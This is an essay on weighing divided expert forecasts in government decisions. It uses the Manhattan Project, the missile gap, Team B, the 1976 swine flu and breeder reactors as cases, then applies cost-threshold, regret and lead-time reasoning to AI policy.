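The argument that should have changed Briggs's mind came from Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham. As foreigners from enemy countries, they could not work on secret radar research, which left them free to think about uranium. Other physicists had mostly considered ordinary uranium or slow neutrons, and a reaction that depends on slow neutrons blows the metal apart before much of it has split. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (March 1940) considered nearly pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons, a possibility the usual arguments against a bomb had overlooked.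 Frisch and Peierls calculated that a pound or two might be enough, when a French estimate of 1939 had been 44 tons. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges their figure far too low but their analysis fundamentally sound.

Their memorandum passed through only two intermediaries, their colleague Mark Oliphant and the government scientist Henry Tizard, before reaching people who could check it. By April 1940 a committee of physicists in Britain, code-named MAUD, was studying the problem. In July 1941 the MAUD Committee (1941) reported that its members had started with "more skepticism than belief" but now thought a uranium bomb was practicable and likely to be decisive. A separation plant would cost about £5 million, and Imperial Chemical Industries estimated that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee admitted that nobody could test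 the main principle on a small scale.

One member, Patrick Blackett, dissented. He accepted that a bomb would work, but he did not believe that Britain could make one by 1943, and he wanted to bring in the Americans. The report's general statement does not mention his objection, but the objection got a second hearing because the government also sent the report to a panel under the minister Lord Hankey. Denis Rickett, who worked with the panel, recalls in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that it heard expert witnesses for five days and concluded that a bomb was feasible. The panel thought two years was too optimistic and allowed for as many as five.

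At the end of August, Churchill's friend and scientific adviser Lord Cherwell told him in a memo that the scientists involved put the odds of success within two years at ten to one in favour. Cherwell himself put them somewhere between two to one against and even money, but he recommended going ahead because it would be unforgivable to let Germany get the bomb first. Churchill agreed within days, without waiting for the panel. The memo is a reasonable model for advisers today because it set the advocates' forecast beside a more sceptical one and gave an argument for acting on either.

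Blackett turned out to be right about the schedule. Brown writes in *U.S.-UK Nuclear Cooperation After 50 Years* that a year after the report, Britain lacked the steel and skilled men to build even a pilot separation plant.

### How the British forecast reached Roosevelt

American scientists were working without the idea of a fast-neutron bomb. In spring 1941 Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of Roosevelt's defence research, asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the uranium programme. Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* recommended six months of intensified work and said that atomic bombs could hardly be expected before 1945. It discussed bombs only in terms of slow neutrons. It mentioned that some British experts expected faster results, but Bush received this dissenting forecast without the physics that supported it. In July another Academy committee told him it could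 promise no immediate applications.

Briggs already had better information. Ord writes that Britain had sent Briggs the MAUD findings, and that he filed them away without showing them to his scientists. Oliphant flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and told the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence about the findings directly. Lawrence then pressed the case in Washington. The Department of Energy gives more weight to an official channel, the American liaison office in London, which had sent a draft of the report to Bush and his deputy James Conant in July. In both accounts, the argument reached Bush without going through Briggs.

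But Compton recorded in May that Briggs too was urging a stronger effort, so Briggs was not simply an obstacle. Ord's account also relies heavily on the writer Richard Rhodes, and the American Institute of Physics cautions in *nuclear fission* that Rhodes sometimes takes a jaundiced view of the pace of American support.

Conant had wanted to shelve uranium work until after the war. The Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014) quotes him as saying in September 1941 that he now had plans for a definite, highly effective weapon and that America had to make it first. Bush went back to the Academy with narrower questions about how much uranium-235 a bomb would need and how much it would destroy. He saw Roosevelt on 9 October, before the answers arrived. Roosevelt told him to move as quickly as possible on research but to return for permission before starting production.

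On 6 November the National Academy of Sciences (1941) reported that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235 and that, with all possible effort, bombs might be available in three or four years. Conant announced the all-out programme on 6 December, the day before Pearl Harbor. Roosevelt returned the report with a handwritten "OK" in January 1942.

| Forecast | First bomb | Cost of plants to separate uranium-235 |
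|---|---|---|
| Academy, May 1941 | Hardly before 1945 | No estimate |
| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | End of 1943 | About $20 million |
| Academy, November 1941 | Late 1944 to late 1945 | $50–100 million |
| What happened | July 1945 | At least $870 million |

The discouraging report of May 1941 gave the right year for the bomb. The British MAUD report, which persuaded Bush, was wrong by a year and a half on the date and by a factor of more than 40 on the cost. But the May forecast came true only because Bush and Roosevelt acted on the British one. Ord calculates that the United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years of the project as in the three before. The MAUD Committee was right that a large enough effort could produce a bomb during the war, which was the point that mattered most to the decision.

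### What the delay cost

Better handling of British advice could have saved between about three months and a year. The lower estimate is the time between the arrival of the MAUD Committee's draft report in July 1941 and Bush's meeting with Roosevelt. The upper estimate counts from autumn 1940, when American scientists came into contact with the committee, and is generous because the British did not reach a firm conclusion until 1941.

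The first test came 45 months after Roosevelt's approval. If everything else had taken just as long, approval three months earlier would have moved the test to April 1945, and approval a year earlier would have moved it to July 1944. The actual gain would probably have been smaller, because American scientists did not identify plutonium, the material used in the first bomb tested, until February 1941. Many lives still depended on the timing, since about half of all German military deaths in the war came in its last ten months. An earlier bomb might have prevented some of those deaths, but the Allies might also have dropped it on German cities, and the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima killed about 140,000 people within five months.

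The German army considered the same question in the winter of 1941–42. Its scientists estimated that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of material, close to the Academy's range. Army officials judged that no bomb could be ready in time to affect the war, and gave up control of the project. They were right, because Germany could never have matched the American effort, and even the Americans did not test a bomb until ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Compton's committee had planned for a struggle that might last a decade or more. The two sides had similar physics but reached opposite decisions, largely because they expected wars of different lengths.

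The Allies correctly judged that a bomb was feasible, but they wrongly believed that Germany was close behind or ahead of them. Their fear was reasonable in 1941, because Germans had discovered fission and much of a leading Berlin institute had been working on uranium since 1940. But while five reviews in Britain and America had examined whether a bomb would work, nobody examined Germany's progress as closely until late in the war. By early 1944 British intelligence believed that the German effort was small, and American investigators in Europe found proof that autumn. The Allied project continued at full speed. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos after learning that Germany had no bomb programme.

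In October 1941 Roosevelt reserved nuclear weapons policy for a small group of senior officials, and Vannevar Bush told the atomic scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. Ord considers excluding them a large mistake, because much of the best early thinking about nuclear weapons came from scientists. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned Truman not to use the bomb before Japan had heard the full terms and had a chance to surrender, but the petition never reached him.

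### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used the same kind of rocket to launch the satellite Sputnik. The United States had no working ICBM. On 7 November a panel of outside experts, originally chaired by the lawyer Rowan Gaither, presented a secret report to President Eisenhower. He had asked about shelters against nuclear attack, but the panel had widened its study to cover all of American defence. It warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy almost all of America's bombers on the ground. Its proposals would have cost about $44 billion over five years, more than a year's defence budget.

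The panel had access to the President, which Frisch and Peierls had lacked, but it did not convince him. Photographs from U-2 spy planes had shown no sign of a large missile force, and Eisenhower adopted only some of the proposals. The panel's conclusions appeared in the press before the end of the year, and Eisenhower could not answer them properly without revealing the secret flights.

The official forecasts were also alarming. American intelligence agencies combine their judgements in a National Intelligence Estimate, and an agency that disagrees can say so in a footnote. In August 1958 the agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or, at the latest, 1962. By August 1960 they had lowered their numbers and split three ways.

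| Agency | Soviet ICBMs on launchers, mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| What happened | 4, not counting test pads | Roughly 100 |

Each military service favoured a forecast that suited its budget. The Air Force would operate most of the American missiles built in response, while the Army and Navy competed with it for money. But bias cannot fully explain the errors, because the CIA would not get any missiles and its forecast for 1961 was still nearly forty times too high. Even the lowest forecast was more than ten times too high. The agencies disagreed about how ambitious the Soviet leaders were, but all assumed that a country able to build a large force quickly would build at least a substantial one. The Soviet government had instead decided to wait for a better design, because its first ICBM was huge and slow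 to fuel.

A president who saw the table in 1960 could easily have taken 50 as the safe lower limit. None of the written dissents contained the right answer, because everyone who wrote one shared the mistaken assumption.

The dispute also went on outside the official estimates. In 1958 Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force, told the CIA that its estimates of Soviet missile numbers were too low. He brought Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile. John F. Kennedy then campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In his last State of the Union message, Eisenhower said the gap showed every sign of being a fiction, but by then he was about to leave office.

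Satellite photographs settled the argument. The U-2 flights over the Soviet Union, which ended when one was shot down in May 1960, had covered so little of the country that the Air Force could say the missiles were in places the flights had missed. The first successful film from a Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. After further missions, the estimate of September 1961 put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented again, estimating about 50 for that summer.

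Kennedy had already increased missile production by then, and the new estimate did not reverse it. The United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 Polaris missiles in submarines. Not all of this was a response to the imaginary gap, since a force able to survive an attack made sense anyway and the Air Force had wanted far more Minutemen. Still, the programme had gained supporters in Congress, industry and the services whose support did not depend on the original forecast being true.

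### Team B, 1976

During the 1960s the agencies made the opposite mistake, repeatedly underestimating how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would deploy. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter pointed this out in 1974, and a board of presidential advisers then proposed that outsiders write a competing estimate. The CIA's director, William Colby, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed.

Three outside teams, known as Team B, worked from the same secret data as the CIA's analysts. Two examined missile accuracy and air defence, and the third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined what the Soviet leaders were trying to achieve. One of its members was Paul Nitze, who had done much of the drafting for the Gaither panel. The team acknowledged that the organisers had picked people who saw the Soviet threat as more serious than the agencies did.

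Pipes's team concluded that the CIA had counted weapons and neglected Soviet intentions. It argued that the analysts assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did, when those leaders wanted to be able to fight and win one. This was a serious point, because Soviet military planning did include fighting a nuclear war as well as deterring one. The team's concrete forecasts were much weaker. It suggested that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice the actual number. It also found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, and argued that the lack of evidence might mean the Soviets had already deployed one. Such reasoning makes a forecast impossible to refute, because finding the system and not finding it would both count in its favour.

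The conclusions leaked to the press around the time of the 1976 election, and opponents of arms control used them. In 1978 a Senate committee supported the idea of competing analysis but criticised this exercise for drawing its members from only one side of the debate. In 1983 the CIA concluded that growth in Soviet military spending had slowed since 1976, and a review in 1989 found that the agencies' regular analysts had overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. The critics whom the organisers commissioned had been even more pessimistic than those analysts.

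Outside criticism was a reasonable response to the errors of the 1960s, but Bush also needed a team to argue for a lower estimate. All the teams should have given probabilities for the same list of events, so that someone could score their forecasts. A government that wants to test its AI timeline this way should commission one group to argue for earlier dates and another for later ones.

### Giving dissent a fair hearing

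People who stand to gain from an estimate should not be the ones who make it. The Air Force's missile figures show why, as does the MAUD Committee's schedule, which came partly from a company that hoped to take part in the work. But independent people can also fail if they know too little. Briggs had nothing to gain from a bomb, but he did not recognise the most important argument for one when he received it. In 1940 Bush barred foreign-born scientists from the uranium committee for security reasons, which excluded Fermi, Szilard and others who knew the subject best. For AI, METR's assessment of Anthropic is a good model of keeping the assessor separate from the developer, except that Anthropic decided what the public could read.

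Recording dissent helps only if the record includes the reasons. Compton told Bush that the British expected quicker results but gave him no reason he could check, and a single sentence about fast neutrons might have saved months. Each dissenter should state a forecast, the main assumption behind it and an observation that would change their mind. Even then, written dissent can become a routine way to defend a budget. Tracking the accuracy of each dissenter's past forecasts makes this harder. The Air Force had badly overestimated the number of Soviet bombers in the mid-1950s, and a reader who knew that would have been more suspicious of its dissenting footnotes on missiles. Someone should also ask which assumptions all the dissenters share, because their disagreements can make a range of forecasts look wider and safer to rely on than it is.

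Direct access to the decision-maker can get a good argument past an official who has withheld it, as Oliphant's trip did. It works equally well for people who are wrong but well connected, and the hydrogen bomb's supporters also used it. It can also achieve little. Einstein's letter reached Roosevelt in ten weeks and led to $6,000 in funding, mainly because nobody who received it could yet say what would make a bomb practical. A dissenter should therefore see the minister with someone competent to question the argument, and the minister should have to answer in writing.

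Secrecy can stop dissenting forecasts from reaching decision-makers at all. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how the American government used nuclear classification after the Second World War to silence critics, whose lawyers often could not see the evidence against their clients. Companies already keep much of the best evidence about AI confidential. If governments classify more of it, they will need to let some independent critics read it.

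Sometimes a government can pay to find out who is right. Suppose an adviser in 1958 gave a 30% chance that the Soviet Union would soon build a large missile force, and that the Gaither panel's $44 billion programme was worth its cost only in that case. Going ahead at once would have wasted an expected $31 billion or so (70% of $44 billion). The Corona spy satellite programme cost less than $1 billion over its whole life. Even a one in three chance of getting its photographs in time would have been worth about $10 billion, provided that waiting for them did not leave the country exposed.

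This kind of information is hard to get on schedule. Corona failed about a dozen times before it returned any film, and the decisive pictures came after an election and a new missile programme. For the atomic bomb, the most useful early step was to obtain a small sample of separated uranium-235, which the Academy wanted in 1941 to narrow its estimate of the amount a bomb would need from a range of 2 to 100 kilograms. No sample could have shown what Germany was doing. A government that hears that a foreign rival is racing towards AGI should fund a check of that claim separately from a check of whether AGI is near. It can count chips and data centres much as Corona counted launchers, but intentions will be harder to establish. Team B had thousands of satellite photographs, and they could not show what the Soviet leaders wanted.

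## Comparing the cost of acting too late with the cost of acting too early

When experts disagree, a minister still has to decide whether to risk acting too late or too early. The months lost on the atomic bomb were a mistake of the first kind, and the missile build-up of the early 1960s was one of the second. A government cannot judge which mistake to fear more from the probability of an event alone. Its advisers also have to estimate how much harm the event would do, how much of that harm the proposed measure would prevent, and what the measure would cost.

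### The threshold rule

Let *p* be the chance of the event, *L* the loss if it happens and nobody has prepared, *r* the share of that loss the measure would prevent, and *C* the cost of the measure. Without the measure, the government expects to lose *pL*. With it, the government pays *C* and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. The measure is worth taking when *C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* is less than *pL*, which simplifies to

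*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *rL* gives a threshold probability, *C*/(*rL*). The measure pays for itself if the event is more likely than that.

Suppose an accident with a new technology would cost a country $50 billion, and an inspection system would prevent 40% of the loss, or $20 billion. If the system costs $2 billion, its expected savings exceed its cost when the chance of an accident is above 2/20, or 10%. Suppose also that most experts put that chance at 3%, but a minority put it at 40%.

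| Cost of the system | Threshold | Majority forecast (3%) | Minority forecast (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4 billion | 2% | Act | Act |
| $2 billion | 10% | Wait | Act |
| $12 billion | 60% | Wait | Wait |

The experts' disagreement changes the decision only in the middle row, where the threshold lies between the two forecasts. Even there, the minister only has to judge whether the minority is likely enough to be right. If that chance is *w*, the overall chance of an accident is 3% + 37% × *w*, which passes the 10% threshold when *w* is about 19%. So the $2 billion system is worth building if the minority has at least a one in five chance of being right.

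The rule's inputs are easy to get wrong. *C* has to include the budget, side effects and any benefits the country gives up. *r* depends on timing, because a measure that takes too long to put in place may prevent nothing. *r* can also be negative, for instance if a ban drives a dangerous activity to a place with weaker controls. The rule also treats ten losses of $1 billion as equal to one loss of $10 billion, but a government may reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster it could not recover from, as people do when they insure their houses.

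### When nobody trusts the probabilities

Sometimes the experts' probabilities are so far apart, or so poorly supported, that the adviser does not want to use any of them. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed an alternative in 1951, now called minimax regret. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turned out than the best available choice would have, given what happened. The rule is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

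In the example with the $2 billion system, an accident costs the country $32 billion if it has built the system ($2 billion plus the remaining 60% of the loss) and $50 billion if it has not.

| | Regret if the accident happens | Regret if it does not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Build the system** | $0 | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| **Wait** | $18 billion | $0 | $18 billion |

Under minimax regret, the government should therefore build. But if the system costs $12 billion, the largest regret is $12 billion for building and $8 billion for waiting, so the government should wait.

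When the choice is between one measure and nothing, minimax regret favours the measure whenever *C* is less than half of *rL*. The threshold rule gives the same answer if the event has a 50% chance. Anyone who uses minimax regret to avoid naming a probability is therefore acting as if the odds were even. This is a poor assumption if every expert thinks the event very unlikely, because minimax regret would still favour the $2 billion system even if they all put the chance at 0.1%.

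The result also depends on which options are considered. Suppose an official adds a $15 billion plan that would prevent 60% of the loss. The lowest possible total cost in an accident is now $35 billion, so the largest regret from waiting rises from $8 billion to $15 billion. The new plan's largest regret is also $15 billion, while the $12 billion system's remains $12 billion. The system therefore becomes the preferred choice, although neither it nor waiting has changed. An official who wants a measure can make it look better by also proposing a more expensive one. Minimax regret is useful for finding cheap measures that would prevent large losses, but a government shouldn't rely on it alone.

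### Swine flu, 1976

This comparison is easier to make for a disease forecast, such as the one behind the American swine flu programme, than for a technology forecast. Suppressing a virus gives up no benefits, and doctors could compare the new virus with three earlier twentieth-century pandemics.

In early 1976 up to 500 recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, caught a new influenza virus. Thirteen fell ill, and one died. The virus resembled the one experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about half a million Americans. Almost nobody under 50 had any protection against the new virus.

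*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written for a later health secretary, reconstructs what happened next. On 10 March an advisory committee met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC). Most of those present privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, though the virologist Edwin Kilbourne thought one very likely. They did not compare their figures, which came out only in an anonymous academic survey and in later interviews. David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote in a memorandum that a pandemic was a "strong possibility". Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. On 24 March President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population.

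The difference between a 2% and a 20% chance of an epidemic could have decided whether to support the vaccination programme. In the academic survey, Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if nobody tried to prevent it. They put the cost of buying and giving the vaccine at $1 for each person in the target group, or $213 million for the 213 million people Sencer wanted to cover. If vaccination prevented half the loss, the programme would be worth its cost when the chance of an epidemic was above 213/3,000, or about 7%, so someone who believed 2% should have opposed it and someone who believed 20% should have supported it.

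Schoenbaum and colleagues used a 10% probability of an epidemic. They found that offering the vaccine to everyone would not give the greatest net benefit, but that a programme for adults aged 25 and over was worth its cost if more than 59% accepted. Their article appeared in September, six months after Ford's decision. A Gallup poll in August had found that only 53% of Americans intended to be vaccinated.

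Some of the people involved did not think a threshold was relevant. Reuel Stallones, the dean of a public health school, described the choice to Neustadt and Fineberg as four boxes, with or without a programme and with or without a pandemic. Public health suffered avoidable harm in only one box, a pandemic without a programme. This is close to minimax regret with the cost of the programme set at zero, and any chance of a pandemic is enough to justify a measure that costs nothing. Mathews reasoned similarly that the probability, which officials had told him was unknown, must be greater than zero, and that this was enough for action.

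The programme also combined the decisions to make the vaccine and to inject people with it, which had different consequences. Manufacturers had to know within two weeks whether to keep buying the eggs in which they grew vaccine, but the decision to inject it could wait longer. One committee member, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would lead them to stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, and got no answer. Sencer's staff had already rejected stockpiling because immunity takes two weeks to develop and air travellers could spread the virus faster than that. Another official worried about the blame if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. Sencer's memorandum offered four options, but Neustadt and Fineberg think he framed three of them to be rejected. It presented manufacture and mass vaccination as a single "go or no go" choice. They criticise the programme for "premature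 commitment to deciding more than had to be decided".

The CDC set aside $100 million of the $135 million for vaccine, $26 million for grants to the states and $9 million for other expenses, according to *Answers to Questions Regarding Swine Flu Program* (1977), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. Stockpiling the vaccine would therefore have saved little of the budget, but it would have avoided almost all of the medical harm.

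Vaccination began on 1 October and stopped on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had been vaccinated. Doctors had found a raised risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk at about 1 in 105,000, with a 1 in 2 million risk of death, which implies roughly 400 cases and 20 deaths. The review *Vaccine Hesitancy* gives a similar rate of one additional case per 100,000 people, and says over 45 million were vaccinated. The pandemic never came. GAO's *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program* counted more than 3,000 claims against the government by December 1978, totaling about $3.2 billion. The government had paid only 11 of them, worth $36,600. There were eventually almost 4,000 claims and 1,000 lawsuits, according to GAO's *Processing of Claims Resulting From the Swine Flu Program*.

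These harms were small compared with those of even a mild pandemic. The pandemic of 1968 killed roughly 34,000 Americans, about 1 in 6,000. If a vaccine prevents 70% of such deaths and kills 1 person in 2 million, it saves lives on average whenever the chance of a similar pandemic is above about 0.5%. In March, most of the committee thought the chance was well above that. By December, there had been almost no sign of the virus for nine months, so even a rare side effect was a good reason to stop.

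Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, defend the programme they had run. They argue that overreaction is the better error when lives are at stake, and that the direct cost of $137 million was tiny compared with that of a pandemic. They accept that the decision to start vaccinating on the evidence from Fort Dix deserves serious debate. Their argument is convincing for making the vaccine but weaker for giving it to everyone before a second outbreak, because the vaccine also put some lives at risk. Neither calculation includes damage to the CDC's reputation, which Neustadt and Fineberg consider a serious cost among doctors, journalists and politicians, though they doubt the wider public was much affected.

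The World Health Organization considered the same outbreak and recommended waiting. Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, attributes this to its member states' limited capacity to respond with vaccine. A country that cannot get enough vaccine cannot carry out mass vaccination, however likely its experts think a pandemic is.

### Fast breeder reactors

The swine flu programme ended within a year. Over several decades, governments spent far more preparing for a uranium shortage that most nuclear planners expected but that never happened.

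An ordinary nuclear reactor runs mainly on uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. A fast breeder reactor turns the much more common uranium-238 into plutonium, and makes more fuel than it uses. Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues explain in *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs* (2010) that this could extract a hundred times as much energy from each kilogram of uranium. Breeders looked essential when planners expected the number of reactors to double every decade, and the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and India started programmes to develop them.

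The American forecast was about twenty times too high. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission projected about 2,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2008, and believed the country had enough uranium for less than 1,000 gigawatts of ordinary reactors. *Fast Reactor Development in the United States* (Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel, 2009) puts the actual capacity in 2008 at about 100 gigawatts. The projected reactors would have produced around four times as much electricity as Americans used in 2008.

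Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the navy's nuclear submarines, had doubts about the technology behind breeders long before anyone could check the forecast. Nearly all breeders use a coolant, liquid sodium, that burns in air and reacts violently with water. After trying a sodium-cooled reactor for a submarine, Rickover concluded in 1956 that such reactors were "expensive to build, complex to operate" and slow to repair. In the 1970s critics also attacked the forecast, and President Carter's advisers told him that the Commission had greatly exaggerated the growth of nuclear power. One of those critics, Thomas Cochran, published a book against the breeder in 1974 and helped write both histories after events had proved him right. Gennadi Pshakin, who wrote the chapter on Russia in the 2010 history, does not share its pessimism about the future of breeders.

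The Commission published three cost-benefit studies of the breeder between 1969 and 1974, and all three favoured it. The results depended heavily on the growth of electricity demand, the supply of uranium, the price of a breeder compared with an ordinary reactor, and the discount rate, which converts future benefits into present value. A benefit of $100 fifty years from now is worth $8.70 today at a discount rate of 5% a year, but only 85 cents at 10%. Cochran and colleagues found that the Commission had chosen unrealistic assumptions that favoured the breeder in each study.

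Even if uranium had become fairly expensive, the breeder would have struggled to pay for itself. At $130 a kilogram, a price the market exceeded only in the late 1970s and after 2005, uranium adds about 0.3 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity. Cochran and colleagues estimate that the higher cost of building a breeder adds about 1.3 cents, on the optimistic assumption that it costs only 25% more than an ordinary reactor. On these figures, a breeder that needed no uranium could break even only if uranium cost more than $560 a kilogram.

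The main American project was a demonstration plant at Clinch River in Tennessee. Its estimated cost rose from $699 million in 1972 to $1.7 billion in 1974 and more than $4 billion in 1983. Carter tried to cancel it in 1977 because of the cost and the danger that other countries would use the plutonium for weapons, but Congress kept paying. When Congress stopped in 1983, the project had spent $1.7 billion. The *C* in the threshold rule includes only money a government can still save, so by then the question was whether a finished plant would be worth another $2.3 billion or more.

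Western countries and Japan reported spending about $50 billion (in 2007 dollars) on nuclear fission and breeder research from 1974 to 2007, but did not report the two separately. The Soviet Union and Russia spent an estimated $12 billion on breeders. None of these programmes had produced a commercially competitive breeder reactor by 2010, though Russia and India were still building new breeders.

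Early research on breeder reactors was reasonable because in 1944 scientists did not know whether there was enough uranium even for a sizeable number of weapons. The case for rushing to build commercial plants was much weaker, because a shortage would have raised the price of uranium gradually and encouraged companies to look for more. A government could have watched the price and kept a small research programme going. Waiting would have cost little, since even a doubling of the uranium price has little effect on the cost of nuclear electricity.

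### Late lessons and false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, collects cases in which governments mostly acted too late. People had noticed the hazards long before anyone controlled them.

Asbestos is one of the clearest cases of acting too late. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, warned about its effects on workers in 1898, but Britain didn't ban the last common form until 1999. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993, although by 1965 scientists had plausible but unproven evidence that it caused mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The first volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* cites a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 victims and saved €19 billion in clean-up and compensation. A full comparison would also subtract the extra cost of using other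 materials for those 28 years, but this would have to be very large to outweigh the benefits of the earlier ban.

The first volume also covers BSE, a fatal brain disease that spread among British cattle in the 1980s. In 1989 an official working party thought it most unlikely that BSE would affect people, but warned that the implications would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong. In terms of the threshold rule, it gave a low *p* and a very high *L*. Ministers and officials mostly repeated the reassurance. The government banned the riskiest parts of cattle from human food that year, but enforced the ban poorly. In 1996 it announced that BSE had probably caused a new human disease, which has since killed 178 people in Britain. The crisis cost British taxpayers close to £4 billion.

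In the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that others had called false alarms, looking for precautions that had proved unnecessary. They judged that regulators had acted against a nonexistent risk in only four: the 1976 swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a fungus that attacked American maize. The rest included risks that turned out to be real, risks scientists were still arguing about, and alarms that had never led to regulation.

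The review shows that many popular examples of false alarms are weak, but it doesn't show that false alarms are rare. The 88 cases had all drawn complaints, so four in 88 is not the share of all precautions that prove unnecessary. The agency's choice of cases for the first volume was also one-sided, although its editors had asked for examples of unnecessary precautions and said they received none strong enough to include.

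The review's categories have a similar effect. If a government restricts a chemical for thirty years and scientists still cannot agree whether it is harmful, the case counts as unresolved, not as a false alarm, even though the country has paid for the restrictions all that time. A rule that costs $1 billion and prevents $10 million of harm is an overreaction, but it is not counted as a false alarm either, because the harm is real. The review leaves out the breeder reactor because governments built it to prevent a shortage, not to protect health or the environment. Many of the costliest overreactions to forecasts about technology may be of this kind.

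### Is one error worse for AI?

Many people who want governments to prepare for early AGI argue that acting too late would be much worse than acting too early. As Sarma and colleagues describe the argument, if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s, unprepared governments could have no safeguards against dangerous capabilities and only confused, improvised regulation. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will only have trained experts and built testing centres too early, and these would have been useful anyway. Sarma and colleagues accept this reasoning for security measures, which they think governments should base on the shorter of the plausible timelines.

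The argument is persuasive for testing centres because they are cheap, but much less persuasive for restrictions on what people can build, which do harm that governments easily overlook. Sarma and colleagues point to rules that favour large companies, hinder open-source developers or get in the way of AI tools that defend against attacks. The harm is spread thinly over many people and years, so it gets less attention than a disaster.

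Compliance costs can entrench incumbents because they are often similar for large and small firms. A $5 million safety audit takes half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million a year, but only 0.025% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion. A government can avoid much of this effect by applying the rule only to the largest developers. The cost of unbuilt innovations is harder to avoid, but an adviser can estimate it without knowing what the innovations would have been. If AI would bring benefits worth $200 billion a year and a rule delays them by six months, *C* is at least $100 billion. The estimate will be rough, but leaving it out treats the cost of delay as zero.

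Sarma and colleagues also warn that people can use the asymmetry to justify almost any amount of precaution. If *L* is large enough, the threshold *C*/(*rL*) is close to zero for almost any measure that does some good. One answer is to count only what each new measure adds. Suppose three measures cost the same and each would prevent 60% of whatever loss remains. The first prevents 60% of the original loss, the second 24% (60% of the remaining 40%), and the third less than 10%. The second measure's threshold is therefore two and a half times the first's, and the third's is more than six times the first's. A very large *L* can justify the first few measures without justifying all of them.

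Comparing the two errors also shows when disagreement about AGI's arrival date matters. The chance of an AI disaster by 2039 is roughly the chance that AGI exists by then, multiplied by the chance that it causes a disaster in that time. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Suppose another group expects AGI sooner and puts the chance at 80%. Suppose also that within each group, some people think AGI would have a 1% chance of causing a disaster and others think 30%.

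| | 1% chance of disaster if AGI comes | 30% chance of disaster if AGI comes |
|---|---|---|
| **20% chance of AGI by 2039** | 0.2% | 6% |
| **80% chance of AGI by 2039** | 0.8% | 24% |

Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion. A testing programme costs $5 billion and would prevent 20% of the loss, so its threshold is 2.5%. A licensing scheme costs $30 billion, including delayed benefits, and would prevent 30%, so its threshold is 10%. Whenever they expect AGI to arrive, people who put the danger at 30% should support the testing programme and people who put it at 1% should oppose it. The date changes the answer only for the licensing scheme, and only among people who put the danger at 30%. An adviser considering the testing programme should therefore ask experts how likely AGI is to cause a disaster and how much of the damage testing would prevent before asking them for another AGI date.

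## Working out the latest date for a decision

Once a measure looks worth its cost, the government has to decide when to begin. Experts who disagree by decades about when a technology will arrive can still agree on when to start, because the starting date depends as much on how long the measure takes to put in place as on when the technology arrives.

### The lead-time rule

Let *A* be the year the technology arrives, *T* the lead time of a protective measure and *D* the year the government decides on it. The measure starts working in year *D* + *T*, so it is ready in time only if *D* + *T* is no later than *A*. The last safe starting date is therefore

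*D* = *A* − *T*

Nobody knows *A*, so the adviser uses the earliest arrival date that the government is unwilling to ignore.

Suppose that in 2026 one expert expects a technology to arrive in 2033 and another expects it in 2050. A measure that takes four years would have to start by 2029 or 2046, depending on which expert is right, so the government can wait three years in either case. A measure that takes 25 years would have had to start by 2008 or 2025, so the government is already late on both forecasts. The disagreement affects the decision in 2026 only for measures that take between 7 and 24 years.

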